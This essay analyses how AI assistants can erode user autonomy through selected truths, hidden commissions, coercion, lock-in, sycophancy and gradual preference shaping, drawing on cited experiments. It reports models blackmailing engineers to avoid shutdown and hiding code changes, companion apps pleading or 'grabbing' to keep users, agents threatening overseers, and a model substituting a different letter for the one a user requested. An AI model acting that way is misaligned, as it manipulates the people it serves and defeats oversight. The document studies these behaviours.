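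Some of the trouble comes from what a user will infer from a selection of facts. Suppose that a hotel has ten features that matter to the traveller, such as its beds, breakfast and location, and that each is equally likely to be good or bad. The assistant reports three good features. If it picked them at random, the traveller should expect half of the other seven to be good as well, which makes

$$3 + 7 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 6.5$$

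good features in all. But an assistant that looks for good news can report three good features whenever there are at least three to be found. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of good and bad features, 968 have at least three good ones, and these contain 5,020 good features between them. The traveller should then expect only

$$\frac{5020}{968} \approx 5.2$$

The traveller would have expected 5 good features before hearing anything. The same three true statements should raise that estimate by 1.5 if the assistant is impartial, but by only about 0.2 if it works for the hotel. A traveller who wrongly assumes that the assistant is impartial will therefore overrate the hotel, which is a failure of understanding as well as a question of independence.

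*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* presents an economic model in which an AI gains both from being accurate and from telling people what they want to believe. Users who understand this incentive can avoid false beliefs by correcting for the predictable part of the bias, but they still learn less because the advice responds less to the facts. Users who underestimate the incentive mistake the bias for information.

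To isolate the question of independence, we need a traveller who knows that the assistant may have selected its reasons for somebody's benefit. There is a good case that this traveller still decides independently, because they weigh true reasons by their own standards and can reject them. Estate agents, barristers and political campaigners all select true reasons for a purpose, and we don't usually conclude that a voter who found a leaflet convincing was under the campaign's control. Every adviser has to leave something out. And if B's advantages are good enough to justify booking it, they remain so regardless of who mentioned them or why.

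The case against is that if the hotels had been the same but A had paid the commission, the assistant would have listed A's advantages, and the traveller might have booked A after weighing them just as carefully. Each choice seems reasonable to the traveller, but the commission has determined which one they make. On Taylor's account, a physician who shapes a patient's beliefs to obtain a particular decision takes over some of the patient's control, and it is hard to see why that would require falsehoods.

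The comparison with barristers and campaigners also overlooks that a jury hears from both sides and a voter can read the other party's leaflet. A traveller who relies on one assistant is closer to a jury that hears only the prosecution. We would think very differently of such a trial, even if everything the prosecution said was true and the jurors knew whose side it was on.

The Bayreuth experiment suggests how much can depend on the adviser's aim. The random draw changed only which provider the chatbot promoted, and the share of correct choices differed by 52.8 percentage points as a result. If we assume that nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the chatbot recommended, roughly half of the investors would have chosen whichever provider the draw selected. The difference was 54.8 points for the bank's chatbot, even though those investors knew somebody had a financial interest. The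 experiment doesn't isolate the effect of selected truths, because Greubel and colleagues classified the arguments by subject and did not report whether each one was accurate. But a chatbot could easily have promoted A by saying truthfully that its purchase fee was only a third of B's.

It seems best to treat independence as a matter of degree. The user's decision lacks independence to the extent that it would change if the assistant's hidden aim changed and the facts stayed the same. If B is so much better that an honest assistant would also have persuaded the traveller to choose it, the commission makes no difference to the choice. If the hotels are close in quality, or the traveller has no other source of information, the assistant's principal may in effect be choosing between them. This standard implies that a barrister arguing unopposed would have some control over a jury, which is a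 plausible reason for having one on each side.

Users may not notice when an assistant appeals to their values to serve someone else's interests. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people with a dilemma chose which of several AI advisers to consult. In 40% of cases, they chose one that reasoned from their values but recommended against their preferred decision. They chose one that matched both their values and their preferred decision in 31% of cases, and one that matched only the decision in 29%. This preference may be healthy, since a challenge from someone who shares your values is often worth hearing. But it also means that a traveller who loves quiet could be more receptive to an assistant that appeals to that value when promoting its sponsor's hotel.

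### When persuasion strengthens autonomy

Many people ask to be persuaded. El-Sayed and colleagues mention the demand for persuasive techniques in education, weight management and learning new skills. Someone who wants to stop smoking might tell an assistant to argue against every cigarette, and the assistant could be quite insistent when the craving is strong. This pressure serves a decision the person has already made, so it helps them live by their own values. The same persistence on behalf of a tobacco company would make that harder, even if the arguments were equally good.

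Persuasion can also help people achieve their own goals by correcting a mistake they would otherwise make. The Bayreuth investors who put in 66 units or less wanted more money, and A was the better choice for them. Only 28.1% of them chose A without advice, compared with 74.4% with a neutral chatbot that promoted A and 85.6% with the bank's chatbot.

But good and bad advice worked in much the same way. Most investors sent very few messages, most often just one, and their choices followed the chatbot in either direction, so many of them probably could not tell whether it was right. An investor who follows a correct recommendation without understanding it gets a better fund but is no better able to resist the next recommendation. To become more autonomous as well, the investor would need to learn why A is better at 40 units and B at 100. A chatbot could teach this in two lines by showing the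 multiplication for both providers and inviting the investor to try another amount. An assistant with a hidden aim has good reason not to teach this, because an investor who can do the calculation will see when it is promoting the wrong provider.

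## Coercion and the options left to the user

Coercion works by removing options or making them worse, typically by threat. A traveller who falls for a sales pitch books hotel B because it looks like the better choice. A coerced traveller may still prefer hotel A, and books B only because A has become unavailable or too expensive. Writers disagree about how broadly to define coercion. Under the narrowest definition, people always notice when they are being coerced, while under the broadest, coercion can happen without any sign.

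### Three accounts of coercion

Most recent philosophical work on the subject starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Nozick held, roughly, that one party (P) coerces another (Q) when six things are true:

1. P wants to stop Q from taking some action.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim is that if Q takes the action, P will do something that makes it worse for Q than holding back.
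4. Q finds this credible.
5. Q holds back.
6. Q does so partly to avoid what P has threatened.

Coercion of this kind works through the victim's decision. If Q does not give in to the threat, P has only attempted coercion. Nozick also leaves out direct force, which earlier writers had treated as a central case.

Threats and offers both take the form "if you do this, I will do that". The usual way to tell them apart is to compare the outcome the person likes less with a baseline, meaning how things would normally stand. Someone who refuses a robber gets hurt, and people can normally keep their wallets without getting hurt, so the robber is making a threat. Someone who refuses a travel agent's price gets no holiday, which is how things already stood, so the agent is making an offer.

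"Normally" is ambiguous, though. In one of Nozick's cases, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* is the standard starting point for later work, uses what ought to happen as the baseline. He holds that a proposal coerces someone if refusing would leave them worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in.

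In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) define coercion as removing meaningful options, or offering options that a person cannot refuse, without interfering with the person's reasoning about them. Coercion in this sense does not require a message. The account from Burr and colleagues is the broadest of the three because it counts any blocked action or added condition as coercion.

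### An unskippable advertisement and a missing hotel

Suppose a free assistant plays an unskippable thirty-second advertisement before it answers. Burr and colleagues regard this as a mild form of coercion. On the baseline method it is an offer, because a user who refuses to watch loses only an answer that nobody owed them. A user who had paid for a version without advertisements would have a right to the answer alone, so the advertisement would leave them worse off than they ought to be. Wertheimer's other requirement would still not be met, because a user who can close the program and look elsewhere has a reasonable alternative. Someone who urgently needs to know how to treat a burn might not have one. Laitinen and Sahlgren would presumably agree about both users, because skipping half a minute of video is hardly a meaningful option, but a person may be unable to refuse an answer they urgently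 need.

Suppose the assistant silently leaves hotel A off its list. It has made no threat, so on Nozick's account there is no coercion. Laitinen and Sahlgren discuss a similar case, in which Spotify's catalogue lacks a listener's favourite kind of music. They treat this as a lack of cultural resources, not as direct disrespect for the listener's autonomy. But a catalogue that never included a genre differs from an assistant that finds a suitable hotel and drops it because it pays no commission. If the traveller has no other way to reach A, the assistant has removed a meaningful option.

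Burr and colleagues' definition seems to cover the missing hotel, since a traveller who never hears of hotel A cannot choose it. Yet they also describe selecting which options to present as part of persuasion. They more or less have to, because otherwise a program that picks ten videos from a catalogue of millions would count as coercing its users. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) classifies the same behaviour as deception, which it defines to include keeping someone unaware that an option is available.

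| | Communicated threat (Nozick, Wertheimer) | Removal of meaningful options (Laitinen and Sahlgren) | Any restriction or condition (Burr and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement the user cannot skip | Usually an offer | Not unless the user badly needs the answer | Mild coercion |
| Hotel silently left off a list | Not coercion | Coercion if the traveller cannot reach the hotel another way | Coercion if the omission blocks the booking, otherwise persuasion |

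As with the false claim that hotel A is full, the traveller has lost only knowledge if learning the truth would let them book A, and London and Heidari's label then fits. But if their employer pays only for rooms booked through this assistant, the traveller could know all about A and still be unable to stay there, so they have lost the option itself.

### How coercion can be covert

A threat that nobody notices cannot change what anybody does, so covert coercion seems like a contradiction. Two cases in *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on Nozick, help to resolve this. Someone who doesn't know that they would be caught and punished for robbing a bank is not free to rob it, but nobody has coerced them. Someone who gives in to a successful bluff has been coerced, although they were free to act all along because the bluffer could not have carried out the threat. Coercion by threat therefore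 depends on what the victim believes about their options, while freedom depends on the options they actually have.

The victim has to know about the penalty, but an assistant can hide almost everything else about it. It can hide the source, for example by presenting its own principal's cancellation rule as the airline's. It can hide the purpose, for example by describing a surcharge on hotel A as a cleaning fee when the principal added it to push people towards hotel B. It can also hide that it is bluffing. In each case the traveller feels the pressure but misunderstands it, so the assistant combines coercion with deception.

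Removing an option can be even more covert, because the victim doesn't need to notice anything. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagines an employer who offers very low-paid work to a destitute person on an island. The offer looks like an improvement, but the employer has been preventing anyone from building boats, so the worker cannot leave to find something better. Zimmerman calls the offer itself coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests instead that blocking the boats is coercive, and that the offer exploits the worker's resulting lack of alternatives.

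An assistant that blocks every good hotel and then finds the traveller a discount at a mediocre one is in the same position as the employer, whichever description is right. The traveller compares the discount with the options they can see and may well be grateful for it. So an assistant can coerce covertly if coercion includes removing options, as it does in this account. If coercion requires a threat, the assistant can hide who is applying the pressure and why, but not the pressure itself.

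### Acting first, setting conditions and making it hard to leave

An agent can also narrow a user's options by acting before the user can object. Suppose it books a non-refundable room for €120 overnight, and in the morning the traveller finds a better one for €110. The traveller can still have the better room, but only by spending €230 in total. Nobody threatened them, and they did not give in, since they never made a choice. This is closer to direct force, in which a person "is acted upon" instead of acting, than to coercion in Nozick's sense.

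Acting before asking is sometimes justified. London and Heidari adapt a case in which two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one who wants to go uptown absent-mindedly boards the downtown train. The other drags them off it. London and Heidari consider this acceptable because the friend knows what the passenger would choose if informed, the passenger is missing a relevant fact, there is no time to explain, and the intervention does less harm than the mistake. With the overnight booking, there was usually time to explain, because the agent could have sent a message and waited. If the agent booked the room for a commission, it also wasn't trying to do what the traveller would have wanted.

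Another route is to make service conditional on payment or personal data. Most such conditions are ordinary commerce, as when an electricity company cuts off customers who don't pay. Burr and colleagues mention a harder case, a German antitrust action over whether Facebook had used its popularity to coerce people into accepting its terms on data collection. Regulators considered whether exploiting the fear of social isolation amounted to extortion or whether users were free to reject the terms. London and Heidari expect the problem to grow as more of life moves online. For instance, a company that controls access to job openings could demand increasingly sensitive information from applicants who have nowhere else to apply.

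Joan McGregor, another philosopher discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains coercion in such cases by bargaining power rather than a baseline. In McGregor's view, a stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker party depends on it, the stronger party can influence whether the weaker one suffers serious harm, and it takes advantage of this. The account suits assistants because people come to depend on them gradually. An assistant might be free for two years while it accumulates a user's notes and contacts, then charge for returning them. This resembles ransomware, software that locks people's files until they pay, which London and Heidari give as an example of coercion. The comparison is imperfect because a company that has stored someone's notes may have some claim to payment, while a ransomware gang has none.

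Making departure costly can have a similar effect without any demand. Suppose, with invented figures, that moving to another assistant would cost a user 60 in time and lost records, and that the user expects to need an assistant for another 24 months. Leaving pays only if the rival is better by more than

$$\frac{60}{24} = 2.50$$

a month. The current assistant can therefore serve its principal at the user's expense by up to that amount, and the user will still have good reason to stay. If the provider makes records harder to export and the cost of moving rises to 120, the margin doubles to 5.

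These arguments show what an assistant could do, but neither London and Heidari nor Burr and colleagues measured how often assistants act first or trap their users, or how much people lose when they do.

### Too few options, or someone else's control

Coercion often damages both adequate options and independence, but a person can lack one and still have the other. If a village's only hotel is full, the traveller has too few options, although nobody is controlling them. If an assistant adds a surcharge to one of three hundred hotels to steer the traveller elsewhere, the options remain adequate by most standards, but someone else has begun to influence the decision.

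Counting hotels can also understate what a threat removes. A robber who demands "your money or your life" lets the victim keep either one, but not both. Similarly, a traveller who faces a surcharge can still stay at A, but not without paying it. Whether this leaves them without adequate options depends on how much the lost option mattered and what else they could choose. A small surcharge is a nuisance to most people, but it might put the only wheelchair-accessible hotel beyond someone's budget.

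People sometimes remove their own options. London and Heidari describe a person who, before going out drinking, installs software that blocks messages they would regret sending. At midnight this person has fewer options and may be furious about it, but the block carries out their own earlier decision. If an assistant imposed the same block to keep them away from a competitor's app, it would remove just as many options and also reduce their independence.

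A program that learns from its users may be able to exert this kind of control especially easily. The philosopher Gideon Yaffe points out that coercers usually aren't set on one particular penalty and will look for whatever makes the victim comply. A human blackmailer has to guess what will work, whereas an assistant could vary a fee or deadline across thousands of users and record who gives way.

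### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The best evidence of assistants putting pressure on people comes from companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Many users say goodbye before they leave, as they would to a person, which gives the app a chance to intervene. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six apps respond. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each app and classified the 1,200 replies by hand.

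Emotional tactics to delay the user's departure appeared in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. About 50 of the 1,000 replies from the other five apps used language of physical restraint, as though the user needed the companion's permission to leave.

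De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of these tactics on people. In their main experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for fifteen minutes, said goodbye, and received either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies. A prominent button to end the conversation then appeared, and they could stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies, except that the plain farewell was slightly cooler, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

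| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains that it did not get an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
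| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five replies kept people talking longer, but not because they enjoyed it. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages in every group. De Freitas and colleagues examined 250 of the conversations that continued and found that people restated their intention to leave in about three quarters of them. Many also stayed polite. One person, after the chatbot "grabbed" them, suggested talking again after eight that evening.

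Another experiment with 1,160 people found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to require much of a bond. The hint was also the most effective tactic, and although people rated it as more manipulative than a plain farewell, it didn't make them any keener to quit. A company that wanted to keep its users would therefore have little reason to use the cruder tactics.

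Most of this is not coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explicitly excludes emotional manipulation and wheedling from the concept, and the button that ended the conversation always worked. Even "No, you're not going" fails Nozick's third condition because it mentions no consequence. The participants' options remained intact, but the chatbot interfered with their independence by using their curiosity and good manners to delay them after they had decided to leave.

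Someone who believes that a companion will suffer when they leave might be in a different position, because leaving is emotionally painful for them and the companion has deliberately made it so. Joel Feinberg's account of coercion could include this case because it looks at how much pressure the victim feels. But the Encyclopedia objects that his account would also count people as coerced when an unusual fear makes them give in to trivial threats. The experiments don't show how strong such pressure becomes, because the participants had only just met the chatbot. Guilt did not explain any of the effects, but it might do so among people who have talked to the same companion every night for a year.

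The extra time was also short, averaging just over a minute and a half for the most effective reply. The audit shows what the apps wrote but not why. Some apps host characters that users created, so a clingy character may be following its creator's script rather than the company's plan for keeping customers.

### Models that threaten people

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study that Anthropic released in 2025, in which models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic reports that later Claude models have improved substantially on the original blackmail tests, but further simulations revealed other failures, such as altering records and hiding a change to code.

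Blackmail is coercion on all three accounts if the victim gives in. An assistant that wants to remain covert is unlikely to use it, because the victim learns that the assistant has an aim of its own. The tests measure whether a model will make a threat in a story, not how a real engineer would respond. A model that blackmails someone to avoid replacement also may not be inclined to threaten a customer over a hotel.

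### Threats between AI agents

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared persuasion, deception and coercion, but the targets were AI agents, not people. In three of its settings, one agent sought approval for something that an overseer agent had good reason to reject, such as code with a security flaw. In a fourth, two personal assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. The researchers told the first agent which kind of influence to use. For coercion, they also gave it tools that could disrupt the overseer's work or raise the risk of reputational or financial harm to a named fictional person.

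The table shows the percentage-point change in approvals, first for all runs in which the agent had the instruction, then only for runs in which it attempted that kind of influence and followed the rules.

| Instruction | Approvals, all runs | Approvals, genuine attempts | Got the preferred meeting time | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | +18.9 | +17.7 | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | +31.2 | +35.5 | 69.7% | 13.4% |
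| Coerce | +5.7 | +15.0 | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Without such an instruction, the first assistant got its preferred meeting time in only 2.7% of runs. Coercion raised this figure substantially, but nearly half of the coercive negotiations ended with no meeting. That share may be inflated because these negotiations were limited to eight turns, while the others were allowed twelve.

Coercion had a small effect on approvals across all runs partly because some agents refused to use it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, declined in 95% of its runs. The larger figure for genuine attempts is biased the other way because it leaves out the agents that refused or broke the rules. In a further analysis that avoids this selection, Smith and colleagues estimate the effect of a coercive attempt at about 6 to 10 points. All the figures for approvals are probably somewhat too high, because an agent instructed to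 influence the overseer could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs stopped at the overseer's first decision.

It isn't clear that the threats achieved anything. Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98% of its coercion runs and won approval in 18%, the same share as Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never made threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 threatened the overseer in every run and won approval less often. When overseers approved a request after a threat, they never gave the threat as their reason, and when they rejected one, they usually named the coercion and said it had not affected the decision. Nozick's sixth condition requires the victim to give way partly because of the threat. If the overseers' explanations are accurate, these agents attempted coercion but won their approvals by argument.

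Smith and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the arguments gave the overseer a respectable excuse for backing down. People and governments sometimes need such an excuse, but it is hard to know whether a language model does. The results are also weak evidence of how people would respond. A model has no savings or reputation to protect and can easily say that a threat is irrelevant. A person might give in at once, or become too angry to accept even a reasonable request.

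### How this compares with the evidence on persuasion

The evidence that assistants can persuade people against their interests is much stronger than the evidence that they can coerce them. The Bayreuth experiment on investment advice randomly assigned the chatbot's hidden aim, and many investors followed its advice with real money at stake. The experiments on AI companions were also randomised and measured behaviour, but the outcome was a minute or so of extra conversation, and the pressure was mostly emotional. The blackmail tests used fictional victims, and the victims in Smith and colleagues' experiment were computer programs.

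This difference doesn't make coercion less harmful when it happens. Researchers can ethically let a chatbot give a volunteer bad advice that costs a few pence, but they cannot have it threaten to publish the volunteer's messages. Removing options is easier to study safely. An experimenter could leave the best hotel off some participants' lists and let half of those participants search elsewhere, which would show how much of the loss came from not knowing about the hotel and how much from being unable to book it.

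An assistant with a hidden aim has good reasons to prefer persuasion to threats. A threat alerts the user, who may complain or leave, and persuasion can achieve as much without that risk. The risk is smaller when the assistant threatens another program. If one traveller's assistant threatens another's and gets the last quiet room, the second traveller may hear only that the hotel was full.

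## Long-term influence and users who are content with it

Deception, persuasion and coercion each act on a particular choice. An assistant that someone consults every day can also change what they believe, what they enjoy and what they can still do without help, all of which affect their later choices. These effects are harder to judge than one bad booking, because a user whose tastes have changed may be happy with the result.

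### How a taste can follow the recommendations

An assistant adapts to its user by learning from their choices, while the user adapts to the assistant by getting used to what it offers. Suppose the assistant books hotel B on every trip. Each stay moves the value the traveller places on B a tenth of the way from its current level towards 95, as they get to know the staff and the neighbourhood. The value started at 70, so after *n* stays it is

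$$v_n = 95 - 25 \times 0.9^n$$

After ten stays, B is worth about 86 to the traveller. After 24, it is worth slightly more than hotel A, which is worth 93, and from then on an honest assistant would recommend B too. An auditor who compared the latest recommendation with the traveller's current preferences would find nothing wrong. The assistant's records would contain 24 bookings that suggest the traveller likes B, but the auditor couldn't tell from them whether the assistant had discovered this preference or created it.

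The traveller still lost about 182 units over the 24 bookings, judged by what they valued at the time of each trip. That is nearly eight times the loss from the first booking. These figures are invented, and a real traveller might grow tired of B instead.

People also adapt by losing practice. Danaher's *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* describes an experiment by Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues in which people solved a river-crossing puzzle on a computer. People whose software showed the permitted moves were faster at first, but those without prompts later solved the puzzle more efficiently and remembered the solution better after eight months.

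Danaher thinks losing some skills is no misfortune. Since a bank's software began sorting Danaher's spending into categories, Danaher has stopped tracking it but saves more money. On this view, a skill is worth keeping up if the task is rewarding in itself or if the user might lose access to the assistant. But people also need some skill to check an assistant's work. Someone who hasn't compared air fares for two years may no longer know what a reasonable fare is, and so may not be able to tell when the assistant starts favouring a sponsor. Young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) said that their abilities and confidence had declined with heavy use of chatbots, though these are their own impressions, not test results.

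### What one flattering conversation does

Much of the research on how assistants change people concerns flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on general requests for advice, posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and descriptions of harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of the general requests, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The models also sided with 51% of the forum writers and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, appears to be the average percentage-point gap between models and humans across the three sets. If so, it understates the difference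 on general requests, where the models' rate was more than double the human one.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how flattery affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which the forum had blamed their side, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or an unflattering chatbot for eight rounds. Flattery made people surer that they were right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. It reduced their willingness to apologise or make amends by 28%, 21% and 10%. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* adds that 75% of people who read an unflattering reply apologised or admitted fault in a letter to the other person, compared with 50% of those who read a flattering one.

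Neither telling people that the reply came from an AI nor making its tone colder changed these effects. People who considered the adviser objective were more strongly affected. Participants also rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the flattering model again, according to The Decoder. Training a model on user approval would therefore tend to reinforce flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 for this reason and admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

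These experiments compare a flattering adviser with a critical one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) points out that this comparison doesn't show whether people who consult a flattering assistant end up with worse judgement than people who consult nobody.

Conlon and Schwardmann made that comparison by giving 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of thirty, which included dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments and forecasting the stock market. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more flattering, or went straight to their decision. The ordinary chatbot was biased towards the user's initial leaning, making 63% more arguments for it than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they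 did without a chatbot. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would drive such people further apart.

This is probably because users learned from the chatbot and discounted its flattery. Their decisions moved closer together when it stated more facts and more opposing arguments, and on tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Extra flattery weakened this convergence but did not push users' decisions further apart than having no chatbot.

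Both sets of results can be right. More flattery was worse than less in both studies. An ordinary chatbot can also give someone a good deal of new information about index funds, but it has only their own account of a quarrel with their sister, so it has less to offer there besides taking a side.

Conlon and Schwardmann's result is less reassuring about hidden aims, because a hidden aim can also bring people's choices closer together. Suppose 90% of travellers who lean towards A would book A, as would 20% of those who lean towards B. An assistant that promotes B to everyone might reduce these shares to 50% and 10%. The gap between the groups would shrink from 70 points to 40, even though the assistant had only promoted B. And users can discount flattery because they know which way it is biased, whereas the Bayreuth investors who knew that a bank had some interest in their choice did no better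 than those who didn't.

### What has changed over weeks and months

None of those experiments lasted longer than one session, so they can't show that anyone's character or habits changed. A few studies have followed people for longer. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, and gave a control group no assistant. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to study people who talked to an AI for five minutes a day. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) simply surveyed the same people repeatedly. The table gives the main results.

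| Study | Length and size | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks, 1,364 people | Compared with a neutral assistant, flattery narrowed people's preference for advice from friends and family over AI by 0.37 points out of 7, and lowered satisfaction with their social lives from 5.70 to 5.51 | Time spent with others, intellectual humility, feeling understood by other people |
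| Shi and colleagues | 28 days, 981 people | Preferences about whom to talk to moved from humans towards AI | No such shift unless the conversations became personal |
| *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* | Over a year, 114 people | Self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20 | Liking for AI did not rise with dependence, but fell |

The changes are small, like the effect of Kalla's eight weeks of covert political persuasion, and most are in what people say they would do. But Ibrahim and colleagues' study suggests that the changes could grow. Users of the flattering assistant felt increasingly well understood over the three weeks, even though the program kept no memory of earlier conversations, so only the users had adapted. An assistant that also learned about its user would presumably have a larger effect.

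When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, liked their chatbot less when it became more flattering. People may enjoy flattery only up to a point.

People's preferences can change without any loss of autonomy. In two further experiments by Shi and colleagues, people said whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and the researchers then assigned them a partner at random. People who talked to an AI became more willing to choose one again, even if they had asked for a human. Some of them may have discovered that the AI listened better than they had expected. We would not usually call it a loss of autonomy when someone tries an unfamiliar food and likes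 it. The survey results are harder to see as benign, because those people became more dependent on something they liked less. But the survey had no comparison group, and average dependence was still near the bottom of the scale.

### When the assistant holds on to an earlier version of the user

An assistant that remembers its user can also fail to notice that they have changed their mind. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested six models in long conversations about a business decision. In one scenario, the model helped an executive think through dismissing a senior employee, and the executive then reversed course and asked for a letter reflecting the new decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the letter in only 4 of 45 runs, usually asking the executive to explain or reconsider, while GPT-5.5 supplied it every time. Yang also tested five of the models without the earlier conversation,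 and they wrote every letter, so the history caused the hesitation.

In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses included that email. Forty-five withheld it, and 36 included an email that announced something else, such as a delay in going public.

Yang then tested this kind of substitution on people, using a scripted assistant. The 360 participants managed an imaginary $10,000 investment and wrote a letter recommending it. When a major backer pulled out, they all decided to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant gave 60 of them a letter that only suspended the investment, without telling them about the change. Forty-five sent it. Their ratings of how inclined the assistant was to question their decision were no higher than those of people who had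 received the letter they asked for.

Participants could ask for changes but couldn't edit the letter themselves, and no real money was at stake, so people might well read a real letter more carefully. The experiment shows how an assistant's picture of its user can override what the user says, but because it took place in a single session, it doesn't show how such a picture develops over months of use.

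### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for these problems in actual use by having Anthropic's models classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They defined a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentic or their actions less faithful to their values. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what a person's values are.

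The most common severe problem was potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in below 1% of those about software development. In one pattern, users asked for a complete script for their romantic messages, including when to send them, and returned for the next instruction after each reply. Some people later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

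Signs that a distortion had actually occurred were rarer. Signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or roughly 720 of the 1.5 million, and signs of distorted actions appeared in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases of distorted values. This is weak evidence that values were unaffected, because people rarely say in a chat that the assistant has changed what they care about, and many may not know. The method also examines one conversation at a time, so it would miss a slow change spread over a hundred of them.

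Most of this influence was not covert in the usual sense, since users asked openly for scripts and verdicts, and the study gives no reason to think Claude was serving a sponsor. Users often seemed pleased with the influence. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Such conversations also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who submitted ratings could explain the increase.

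### Whether endorsement is enough

Danaher argues that people's own judgement is authoritative about whether a choice has made them happy. This comes close to saying that if people approve of what an assistant has done to them, nobody else is entitled to say they have lost anything. The argument is plausible for happiness, since the traveller who has come to love hotel B is surely the best judge of whether they enjoy staying there. But someone can enjoy a thing without having come to want it in a way that makes the desire their own.

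Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* gives the objection a philosophical basis. People have desires about things like hotels and cigarettes, and they also have desires about which of these desires should move them to act. An addict who takes a drug while wishing not to want it is, in an important sense, acting against their own will, while an addict who is glad to want it is not. Frankfurt holds that it matters whether people identify with the desires they act on, but not how they came to do so. On this view, the traveller on their 25th trip has nothing to complain about if they are happy to be someone who likes hotel B.

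The difficulty is that an assistant that can shape a desire may also be able to shape the user's approval of it. Danaher quotes the scientist David Krakauer, who compares recommendation software to the lotus in the *Odyssey*. Sailors who ate the lotus stopped wanting to go home, and wept when Odysseus forced them back to the ships. They wholeheartedly approved of their new desire, but only because they had eaten the lotus.

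Gerald Dworkin's account is better suited to the lotus case. He describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them. In earlier work, he also required "procedural independence", meaning that manipulation or deception must not have distorted the reflection. The sailors fail this requirement. The traveller's case is less clear, because they can still think well about hotels but don't know that a commission determined which ones they experienced.

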